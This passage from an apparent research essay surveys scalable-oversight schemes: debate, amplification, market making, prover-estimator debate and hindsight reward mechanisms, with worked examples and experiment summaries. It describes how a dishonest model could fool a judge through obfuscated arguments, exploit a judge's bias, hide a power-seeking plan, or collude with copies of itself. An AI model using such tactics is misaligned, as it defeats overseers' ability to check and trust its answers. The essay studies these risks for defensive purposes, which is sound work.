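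Amplification might also be unsafe, depending on how the people in the tree work. Christiano gave the example of a person who handles a task by asking for several solutions, adding a random one, and keeping whichever scores best. If people do this throughout the tree, the process amounts to trial and error and brings back the dangers of reinforcement learning. Pure amplification avoids those dangers only if H breaks tasks down in some other way.

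Training on debate alone leads a model towards whatever behaviour wins debates, which is harder to predict than HCH. It also gives up per-step myopia. Training only partly on debate may not restore it because, according to Hubinger, even some training on a reward for the whole debate could strongly push a model towards planning ahead.

The complexity results for amplification apply only at its limit, where M exactly matches the assisted human. Changing the loss changes which model is optimal. With w at 0.7, for example, the optimal M might differ from Amp(H, M) in order to win more debates, and the step-by-step proofs would no longer apply. Nobody has proved a result for the mixture. With w at 0, H could recover the result for ordinary debate by passing on M's arguments unchanged and judging without help, but then the assistance would contribute nothing.

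Two schedules that both end with pure imitation have the same theoretical limit, but after finite training they may produce different versions of M because one spent longer on debate. Hubinger's claim that the scheme can inherit the safety of amplification is therefore about the limit.

### When a human stands between the model and its moves

The case for debate relies on self-play reaching an equilibrium, but in Hubinger's procedure assisted humans make the moves. Rohin Shah asked why that case should still hold when those humans don't behave as though they are in a zero-sum game.

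Shah imagined M advising someone who plays rock-paper-scissors and is reluctant to play paper. Whenever M recommends paper, the player has a one-third chance of choosing rock instead. To be unpredictable, the player should make each move a third of the time, so M must recommend paper 50% of the time. The player ignores a third of those recommendations, which leaves paper at 33% and contributes 17% to rock. M must then recommend scissors 33% of the time and rock only 17%.

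Imitation instead teaches M to recommend each move equally often, because the player who receives this advice makes each move equally often. The player then distorts the new advice, M copies the resulting moves, and the cycle continues.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advice from M | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Moves the player then makes, which M copies | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Moves after the player hears the copied advice | 44% | 22% | 33% |
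| Moves after many rounds of copying | 67% | 0% | 33% |

Each round of copying removes another third of the paper. By the third row, an opponent who always plays paper will win 11 more games in every 100 than it loses. In the end, it will win 33 more.

The same thing could happen in a debate. Suppose M advises H to cite the passport office's official timetable, but a third of the time H tells a story about a friend's passport instead. If official timetables win debates, the reward trains M to recommend them more often to make up for H's habit, while imitation trains M to tell more stories.

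Shah suggested a defence, which Hubinger accepted. If people trust H enough to use amplification at all, Amp(H, M) should be more capable than M alone. The rock-paper-scissors player fails this condition because M would do better by making the moves itself. Developers could check for this by having M argue against the assisted human. If M won more often, H would be making M's advice worse. Shah noted that the weaker condition, that M's advice should lead H to true and useful arguments, might still conflict with training M to imitate H.

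Hubinger was not very worried about the debate's exact equilibrium, because he mostly wanted the process to end as amplification. The example gives little support to this reply, since pure imitation leads to the worst row of the table. Hubinger also expected that M and Amp(H, M) would become nearly identical in most cases, so that training on debate alone would recover the ordinary equilibrium. But for this player, M can match the assisted human only by never recommending paper, which keeps M away from the equilibrium.

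However, the player is an extreme case because they add only a bias to M's advice. H is supposed to combine several answers into something better than any of them, and might notice and correct a habit that kept losing debates. The objection is therefore serious for habits that H doesn't notice, especially when the judge, who is also H, shares them. A judge who likes stories about friends' passports would reward M for suggesting them, so both training signals would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

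### Odd and even turns

Hubinger's procedure gives one reward to the even-numbered arguments and the opposite reward to the odd-numbered ones. A commenter doubted that this would produce two opposing sides. They argued that if H can recognise the right answer, M will learn to give it on every turn, since whichever side gives it does well. The commenter thought training might instead produce one continuous line of thought, with M using the text so far to bring the debate to a good end and to predict what the human will say.

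Debaters in the original game may also defend the same answer, so agreement is not a fault in itself. If H finds them equally helpful, each wins half the time and neither has a reason to change. In the 2018 discussion, Geoffrey Irving said that once both debaters give the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. He was more concerned about what happens near that point, and whether debaters might be drawn to agree on a slightly wrong answer.

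In the passport example, both sides might say "yes, by 3 February", where the "yes" is right but the date is wrong. Either side could win by pointing out the mistake about the post, so the reward favours a correction if M knows about the post and H values the correction. But if H rewards agreement or cares only about the "yes", the date will go uncorrected.

Imitation makes opposition even less likely. Hubinger's procedure asks the assisted human what argument they would give next, without telling them to disagree with the previous one. A cooperative person will often add a supporting point. An M that mostly imitates such people will learn to do the same and get little practice at finding mistakes, which is what the debate was supposed to contribute.

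Developers could ensure that the debaters disagree by making the second one defend the second most probable answer, as Hubinger does in the overview. But this requires the second debater to argue for something it doesn't believe, and overseers would then need to distinguish this permitted dishonesty from the kind they want to prevent. In the amplified version, developers would also be training M to imitate people defending answers they think are wrong.

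A less drastic change would be to ask the person on odd turns for the strongest objection to what came before, and to accept "none" as an answer. That person would still act as a critic, but nobody would have to defend a falsehood. The final comparison would be less natural, though, because H would have to decide whether an honest "none" was more helpful than the argument it left unchallenged.

### Helpers that are copies of the debaters

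The clearest way copies of M can help the judge is by letting H examine more than one part of an argument. Wei Dai, a commenter in the 2018 discussion, worried about answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Alice's confidence may be right on average even if she is overconfident about half of her points. Bob can then attack the worst of those.

Suppose ten hotel reviews support Bali and each has an 80% chance of being accurate. About two of them will be wrong, and Bob needs to expose only one. An unaided judge who follows a single line of argument sees only the review that Bob exposed. An assisted judge can ask copies of M about the other nine, learn that eight are accurate, and conclude that the case for Bali is still strong.

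Another commenter pointed out that Alice could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, because Bob would have no time to repeat it. H could ask a copy of M to run it again if there were enough computing power. Christiano suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which might reveal any flaw the other had inserted on purpose. Hubinger's procedure keeps a record of each argument, which could give the judge's helpers similar access.

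How much consulting copies of M helps H depends on why the debater was wrong. In the passport debate, M may have the information about the five days in the post but leave it out to help its side. A copy asked the neutral question of how long delivery takes has no side to help, so it may mention them. But if M mistakenly treats the two weeks as including the post, its copies will too, and H will get the same wrong answer again from a source that seems independent.

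This is especially likely for a kind of knowledge Barnes described. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the data the model has seen. H cannot check in a debate whether the rule worked without going through the data. Asking a copy of the model doesn't help much, because the copy learned the same rule from the same data.

The more two models' errors overlap, the less each can protect against the other's mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives bounds on this overlap for two models that judge the same claims. The share of claims that both get wrong is at most the lower of their two error rates. It is at least the product of those rates, unless their errors tend to fall on different claims.

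Suppose the debater and the helper are each wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. If the helper makes exactly the same errors as the debater, both are wrong on 10%, and the helper catches none of the debater's errors. Asking ten copies of that helper instead of one would still catch none.

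Even separate models may not be very independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It warns that this could undermine panels of model judges. Consistent with that warning, Carro and colleagues found that no method of combining the verdicts of several language models significantly improved accuracy, even as the number of judges grew.

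Choosing a helper from another family of models is only a partial remedy. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their common blind spot. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, made errors that were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, and harder to detect. This is a reason for caution about Hubinger's plan to let helpers inspect debaters with transparency tools. However, the experiment had models judge fixed claims, and the paper notes that errors may be more correlated when models judge each other's arguments.

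Copies of M may share motives as well as mistakes. Barnes gave the example of a model proposing a plan that would secretly give it a lot of power. Even if M wants power and recognises that the plan would provide it, the opponent in a debate has a competing incentive to expose this, because it can win by doing so. A helper that advises the judge has no such incentive, because the reward goes to the two sides and nobody can score the helper's advice against the truth. Only the risk penalty gives the helper a reason to speak up, and an overseer who relies on copies of M computes that penalty.

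Hubinger expects the reward to teach M to present information in a form that people can use, which could make M easier to oversee. But the reward also trains M to give answers that change what a person does, which could encourage M to trick the person. Because the same M advises both the debaters and the judge, it can use what it learns about influencing one when it advises the other.

Christiano's setup offers some protection, because M has to defend every sub-answer as though it were the main answer. A helper that hid the five days in the post could then lose to a rival answer that mentioned them. For this to work, developers would have to hold separate debates on some of the judge's sub-questions. Christiano also suggested training M to predict how a debate about each sub-question would end, which would give the judge an answer without running the debate.

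## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Copies of M can help H only with questions that M can answer. A dishonest debater can exploit this by basing its argument on questions that neither side can answer. Both debaters may then know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and encountered it in 2020 while testing debate on people.

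In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people who knew physics debated physics problems in front of judges who did not. One problem was how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. Changes to the debate rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions or shifting the meaning of an ambiguous word. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which they thought might limit both debate and amplification.

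### A factor that nobody can find

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Suppose the question is whether this number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, without revealing the factors. The honest debater runs the test and argues that it is reliable.

The dishonest debater says the number is prime. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could reliably tell could find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

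The dishonest debater can again split whichever claim the debate turns to. After 20 splits, there are about a million ranges. If only one contains a factor, an honest debater who chooses branches at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. Otherwise, H checks a range, finds no factor and concludes that the dishonest debater was right.

The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof of the test contains a mistake. H then has two long arguments, each said to contain an error. Every step H checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

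Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The honest physics arguments were harder to tell from the dishonest ones because they were long too. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. H often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim.

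The general method is to support a false answer with a related claim that has about an even chance of being true. Suppose F is false, and the debater picks a statement A without knowing whether it is true. It then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each of them in the same way with new statements. After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can only guess which.

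Debating whether an argument is obfuscated is difficult because an expert may suspect it only from a sense, developed over years of solving similar problems, that the approach is messy. That sense is hard to justify to a lay judge. If developers could check every step, they could also skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate H read both arguments in full.

The finding undercuts the complexity results, which assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, H can trust answers only to problems in a class called MA, instead of PSPACE. MA contains problems whose answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time judge can check using randomness. In practice, an argument would have to be small enough to search for errors at random, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few.

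The experimental evidence is weaker than the theoretical argument. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters can construct arguments whose flaw nobody can find. The team had constructed and looked over several such arguments, and it seemed that people could get good at making them with practice.

### How the problem reaches both designs

In market making, Adv can cite M's most probable answers to smaller questions. Suppose Adv divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. M cannot determine which one, so it gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, and its most probable answer for each range is "no factor". Adv cites all ten answers, and H concludes that RSA-2048 is prime.

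Adv could then cite the primality test to move the forecast back. H would have two arguments with opposite conclusions and no way to find the bad citation. The proof that market making gives correct answers does not cover this case, because it assumes that M already answers every smaller question correctly. Unlike the errors that compound through a long sum, this one can occur even when M's ten probabilities are as good as anyone could make them.

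An assisted judge has the same problem. If H asks ten copies of M about the ten ranges, all ten answer that there is probably no factor. A reply in the discussion of *Debate update* describes the equivalent problem for amplification as a split that includes questions the model can't answer. H cannot always distinguish such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree. Cross-examination doesn't reveal the error either, because a saved copy of the debater can't locate the factor.

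M has the information that the ten answers cannot all be right, but H loses it by turning each probability into a plain "no". Multiplying the ten probabilities as if they were independent would not recover it, because that gives a 35% chance that the number is prime. H also needs to know that the claims are connected, because if nine ranges are empty, the tenth is not.

### Prover-estimator debate

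*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps these probabilities throughout the debate. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, has to say how likely each claim is but doesn't have to find the flaw.

A debate about a yes-or-no claim goes like this:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
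2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, taking account of how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol works out how likely the original claim is if those probabilities are right, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure.
5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim.
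6. In the last round, H judges the remaining claim directly.

Rewards grow by a factor r in each round:

Prover's reward in round k = rᵏ × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". In the last round, H's verdict of 1 or 0 replaces the new probability. The prover also gets a starting reward, which on average equals the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

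Suppose the claim is that most of nine reviewers recommend a hotel in Bali. Six of them do, but H has time to read only one review. An honest prover says the claim is true and offers nine sub-claims, one for each reviewer. Let r be 3, so the first round multiplies rewards by 3 and the second by 9.

A dishonest estimator starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.4. It can then give accurate figures for the reviews or keep up the lie. To keep up the lie, it must assign a 60% chance to the majority failing, which requires at least two of the six favourable reviews to be false. If it spreads this doubt evenly, it gives each of the six a probability of 0.8.

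| | Honest estimator | Lies, then gives accurate figures | Keeps up the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate for the claim | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prover's average starting reward | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Estimate for each favourable review | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Probability this implies for the claim | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reward in round 1 | 0 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 0 |
| Reward in round 2, when H reads a review | 0 | 0 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 |
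| Prover's total | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The lie reduces the starting reward by 0.6, but the estimator loses 1.8 later, whenever the lie is discovered. The estimator does best by being honest from the start.

### Why the argument must be stable

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can win against any estimator. In the example, it depends on how the errors add up. If the estimator is wrong by 0.1 on each of the six favourable reviews, its estimates imply that an average of 0.6 of them are false. Overturning the majority requires two false reviews, so the probability for the whole claim can be wrong by at most 0.3. That is at most 3 times the error on each review, so r is 3.

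Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A split is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the main claim's probability by at most ρε. If r equals ρ, the larger reward in the next round offsets how thinly a dishonest estimator spreads its error over the sub-claims. The prover must also know the right answers to its own sub-claims.

An argument in which every step is essential fails this test. Suppose an honest prover offers a correct ten-step proof. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 0.9, in effect claiming that one of the steps is wrong without saying which. These figures are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in the first round. The prover then picks a step, H confirms that it is correct, and the prover earns 9 × 0.1, or 0.9. An honest estimator would have given the prover 1.0, so the estimator benefits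 from lying. If each step split into ten more, and each of those into another ten, the prover would earn only 0.081.

Raising r to 10 would make honesty the better strategy again, but training would require more debates. The number of debates that developers must run before they get a useful signal grows as ρ raised to the number of levels. With six levels of nine sub-claims, the full tree ends in 531,441 claims, but with a ρ of 3 the number of debates scales with 3^6, or 729. With ten essential steps at each level, ρ is also 10, and debate is no more efficient than searching the whole tree.

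The definition of stability has changed since 2025. The original paper defined it using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. This led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reported a proof that, under the original definition, a stable argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom of the tree have enough independent evidence behind them. The proof uses a method of majority voting that goes back to John von Neumann. Somebody must still decide whether the evidence is independent (nine hotel reviews are weak evidence if the owner wrote six of them), and nobody knows how well H can do this.

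The requirement is natural for claims that depend on imprecise human judgments. For example, researchers who combine many scientific studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. The requirement is less natural for mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

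### What happens to a dishonest prover

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the claim into the same ten ranges. The primality test shows that the claim is false, so the estimator gives it a probability of 0, and the prover gets no starting reward. The estimator then gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9 and adds that exactly one is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover also earns nothing in the first round.

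The prover now has to pick a range and say whether the 0.9 is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.9 each time. One time in ten, the range contains the factor and the prover loses 8.1. The average gain is zero, as it is if the prover always says "too high". To do better, the prover needs to know where the factor is. An honest prover would have collected the starting reward of 1.

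Soundness generalises this. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover and whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth on average. Against this estimator, the prover can expect almost nothing beyond its starting reward, which depends on how often its answers are right. This part of the theorem does not require stability. If the prover can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects the answer even if it is true.

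The proof constructs the estimator by starting with even odds and correcting them each time the prover has a way to detect an error. The corrections require the true answers, so nobody could carry them out. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The bound on its size also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For nine sub-claims that is about 134 million, so each split must have few sub-claims.

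The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the prover could still get away with a lie on some of them. It also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds its best response, which is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

The estimator must also have the information the prover has. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover can find the flaw and the estimator cannot. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models and that the result would not hold if the prover were much stronger. Two copies of one model come close to meeting this assumption, provided the estimator has access to the prover's reasoning or the context it worked from.

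### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

Some of these restrictions are avoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same stable problems without asking the second debater for any probabilities. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob first checks whether the conclusion depends too delicately on those answers, and Alice loses if it does. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, with odds that reflect how much the conclusion depends on it, and the debate continues on that part.

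Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 research papers support some conclusion and says that 66 do. If most of the papers don't support it, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers support it, a single error would have reversed the result, and Bob could have objected at once.

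In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. But catching a false answer reliably can take many debates. With a ρ of 3 and six levels, Bob has at least a one-in-729 chance of catching a false answer in a single debate, and about 2,200 debates would raise that minimum to 95%.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for it. Even if Bob is honest and sees the whole tree, he and the judge together need a number of human judgments that grows as ρ raised to the number of levels. The difficulty therefore comes from the delicate arguments themselves and would affect any debate of this kind. To escape the limit, a protocol would have to use something more, such as knowledge of how people reach their judgments or the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

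### The estimator and the market maker

The estimator resembles M in market making, and the prover resembles Adv. In each pair, one model assigns probabilities and the other is rewarded for finding errors in them. The first model does best when it leaves no error that the second can find. This comparison is an interpretation, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not cite market making. They do say that the same obfuscated arguments occur in amplification.

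Adv earns the size of any change in M's forecast, in either direction. If Adv had H open one of the ten ranges at random, M's forecast for that range would move by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 once in ten, so Adv would earn 0.18 on average from guessing. The prover, by contrast, has to name the direction in advance, so it earns nothing on average from guessing. A similar rule for Adv might make market making less noisy, but nobody has worked out how it would affect the rest of the design.

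M and the estimator also predict different things. M predicts H's settled judgment, even if that judgment is mistaken. The estimator predicts whether each claim is true, although the only check on its predictions is H's verdict at the bottom of the tree. Users receive M's forecasts as answers, whereas in prover-estimator debate the prover gives the answers and the estimator is the critic.

Prover-estimator debate also lacks market making's per-step myopia. An honest prover facing a consistent liar gets no reward in the first round and has to steer the debate towards a later round with a larger reward. Both models must therefore plan for the whole debate.

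### Do the original examples remain unsolved?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 report. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original problem was to avoid being fooled while still accepting honest arguments that look the same.

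The ten-step proof and the ten ranges illustrate her point. In both cases the estimator can give 0 for the conclusion and 0.9 for each part, and the prover does badly, even though the proof is correct and the claim about the ranges is false. The long physics arguments were delicate in the same way, so the protocol would reject honest ones along with dishonest ones.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because most of what a model has learned can be supported by a short, stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to identify cases where the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether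 a proposed lemma is sound, but nobody can quickly tell whether a given range contains a factor of a large number.

Irving agreed and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets designed to reveal the problem. He thought most studies since 2020 had been too small to detect it. Jacob Pfau, another participant, proposed asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a valid but unusual proof, so an honest one would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence of that.

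### When the judge has a consistent bias

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what happens if H always finds cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. The prover chooses how to word the sub-claims and which ones to pursue, so it can exploit this bias.

For example, suppose H gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a hotel is unpleasant at night, but 0.9 to the claim that it has lively music until dawn. Suppose also that the second claim implies the first. An estimator that predicts both of H's probabilities is inconsistent by 0.7, and the prover earns a reward for pointing this out. If the estimator lowers the second figure to 0.2 to stay consistent, it loses when H judges that claim directly. Starting at 0.9 is no safer, because the prover could instead choose a split with gloomy wording.

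Irving accepted that this is a serious problem, because the protocol only speeds up a computation that the bias may already have made unsafe. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error and hoped to see more work on them. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

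### Training the protocol on small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator, both starting as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Each debate was about a claim that a particular answer to a question was correct. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages that are often several thousand words long.

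Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. Every round trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the correct labels for the sub-claims. Every fifth round also trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. When Guan and Hou tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed close to zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

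A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first sub-claim did not represent the main claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, although it had access to the passage. The estimator has nothing useful to estimate if the prover cannot split a claim sensibly, and the prover can learn little from an estimator that always outputs 0.5.

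Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not produce good behaviour under ordinary training. They describe the failure as structural, not merely a matter of scale. Their results show that this training set-up failed, but do not establish the broader conclusion. The prover in the main experiment received at most 20 updates, one every five rounds. Guan and Hou also say that models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. They report neither the final accuracy on the reading questions nor how the trained models compared with ordinary debate.

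The source of the reward also limits the conclusion. In place of ground truth, Guan and Hou used a majority vote over repeated checks by larger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models' verdicts were noisy, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. The judge was also stronger than the debaters, while the protocol is meant for a judge who is weaker. The estimator learned directly from the larger models' labels, whereas in the theoretical protocol it learns from consistency checks and from H's verdict on a single claim at the end.

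The experiment did not test obfuscation either. The debates were short, none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the training failed before a test would have been informative. The experiment is also weak evidence about debate training in general, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports success with ordinary debate on mathematics problems. Guan and Hou propose starting again with claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable before giving it an opponent.

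## Paying for arguments in hindsight

Market making rewards Adv as soon as M's forecast changes, even if the argument later turns out to be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose waiting until H has heard everything, then rewarding each argument according to how much it helped. Their scheme covers any decision H has to make, not only a forecast.

Suppose the event in their example is the cancellation of H's flight to Bali, which initially has a probability of 0.10. The first fact, that the airline's pilots have voted to strike, raises the probability to 0.40. The second, that most such votes end in a settlement, lowers it to 0.20. If H pays immediately, a seller who knows both facts does best to mention only the strike vote.

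### What information is worth before and after H sees it

The example scores H's forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Information is valuable if it improves the expected score of H's forecast.

After hearing about the vote, H thinks the probability is 0.40. From that point of view, a forecast of 0.40 scores 0.311 better on average than the old forecast of 0.10. After hearing about past settlements as well, H thinks the probability is 0.20, and the improvement over 0.10 is only 0.044. The seller would therefore give up 0.267 by adding the context. (These averages follow from the paper's probabilities. The paper itself gives only the gains if the event happens, which are 1.386 and 0.693.)

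Before H sees the information, H can only judge its value by averaging over what it might turn out to be. In the paper's full set of probabilities, the pilots would have voted to strike only one time in 16. Otherwise, H would learn that there was no vote and lower the forecast slightly, to 0.08. Finding out whether there was a vote is therefore worth about 0.022 on average.

By inspecting information, H learns its content, but not whether some other fact would undermine it. In the example, H could partly make up for this by inferring something from the seller's silence. Two times in three, the context would strengthen the news of the vote and raise the probability to 0.50. A seller with that context would reveal it, because the reward would rise from 0.311 to 0.511. If H knew that the seller had the context, whether favourable or not, H could infer from the seller's silence that it was unfavourable.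 The example therefore applies best when H does not know what else the seller knows.

### Scoring each contribution at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the marginal value mechanism for training AI models. Developers run as many copies of a model as they need, all with the same knowledge.

1. H notes what decision to make without any help.
2. A copy of the model contributes some information, and H notes what decision now looks best.
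3. Further copies do the same, until one expects that anything it could add would earn less than saying nothing.
4. H looks back with all the information and estimates how much each contribution improved the decision.

Reward for a contribution = H's final estimate of (value of the decision after it − value of the decision before it) − cost of the contribution

The table applies this to the flight, ignoring costs, with sums again computed from the paper's probabilities. H ends at 0.20, so the hindsight reward weights the first column by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. The last column shows what Adv would earn in market making if M's forecast moved the same way.

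| Contribution | Gain if the flight is cancelled | Gain if it isn't | Hindsight reward | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote alone (0.10 to 0.40) | 1.386 | −0.405 | −0.047 | 0.30 |
| The context afterwards (0.40 to 0.20) | −0.693 | 0.288 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| Both at once (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.693 | −0.118 | 0.044 | 0.10 |

In hindsight, the news of the vote alone made the forecast worse, because 0.40 is further than 0.10 from the probability of 0.20. A copy that expects another to supply the context does best by giving both facts at once. Adv would earn more by giving the facts separately, at least until M learned to anticipate the context.

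The same rule works for choices that are not forecasts. Suppose H would choose Alaska without advice. H switches to Bali after an argument about the weather, back to Alaska after one about the passport, and to Bali again after one about expedited passport service. If H finally rates Bali at 8 and Alaska at 5, the three arguments earn 3, −3 and 3. Katja Grace's scheme would have rewarded all three changes of mind.

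The total reward is always the difference in value between H's first and last decisions, as H judges them at the end, so releasing the information piece by piece cannot increase it. The copies could still collude to raise the total, because the game isn't zero-sum. For example, they might all leave out the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set no limit on the number of copies, so that there can always be another one with an incentive to break the collusion. In the example, that copy would earn 0.092 for doing so.

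Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the mechanism as a generalisation of market making, but developers end up with the model that supplies the information instead of the one that predicts H's judgment. H also has to make a decision after every contribution and then reassess them all, whereas market making needs only a single verdict. Each copy has to consider how later copies will respond, so the design loses the per-step myopia that Hubinger valued in market making.

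### When H's final view replaces the outcome

An older mechanism does the same thing when the true outcome becomes known later. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) proposes paying each person for how much their information improved the group's forecast, measured against what happened. If the flight were cancelled, the person who reported the vote would get 1.386 and the person who added the context would lose 0.693. The marginal value mechanism replaces the outcome with H's final estimate of it.

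Paying for marginal information avoids rewarding people for repeating what H has already heard, but it makes each payment depend on the order of the reports. Suppose two people each see one coin, and the question is whether the coins match. The first report leaves the probability at 0.50 and earns nothing. The second settles the question and earns 0.693, although neither report is useful without the other. Conitzer also considers the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages over every possible order and would give each person 0.347. In the marginal value mechanism, one copy can avoid the problem by reporting both coins, if it knows about both.

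Using H's final view instead of the outcome creates a more serious problem. For forecasts, the reward follows the same formula that Srinivasan and colleagues use, with H in place of their last forecaster. They point out that a forecaster may gain by misleading the last one, because the payment tends to be higher when the final forecast is more certain. If a false story moved H's forecast from 0.10 to 0.99 and nobody could correct it, the copy that told it would earn 2.22, about fifty times the reward for the two true facts about the flight.

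Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that the last forecaster has much information that the earlier one lacked. The vote and the context also fail the independence condition in their proof. The context alone would lower the forecast only from 0.10 to about 0.085, but after the news of the vote it lowers the forecast from 0.40 to 0.20. Corrections usually work like this because their importance depends on the claim they correct.

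Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead assume that H reasons ideally. In their framework, a model's statement counts only as evidence that the model said it, and H is assumed to know how much weight to give such statements. If a real H gives them too much weight, looking back at all the statements will not correct the mistake.

### What the copies say in equilibrium

Suppose each copy maximises its own reward and correctly anticipates how the others will respond. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the first copy will then say something that no later copy can profitably extend, and the others will stay silent. If several contributions have this property, the first copy chooses the one to which H would give the highest value immediately after hearing it.

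In the flight example, the news of the vote alone does not have the property, because the next copy could profit by adding the context. The news and the context together have it, if the copies know nothing else that matters. The first copy therefore gives both, and H goes straight to 0.20. As in debate, the possibility of a reply improves the opening statement even if nobody replies.

The full condition also accounts for later replies. A reply does not rule out an opening statement if another copy could profitably defeat the reply, unless that counter-reply can itself be profitably answered, and so on. Taken literally, the paper's definition also counts additions that earn zero as extensions. Silence earns zero, so every statement could then be extended forever. The result makes sense only if a profitable extension must earn more than zero.

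### True claims that cost too much to defend

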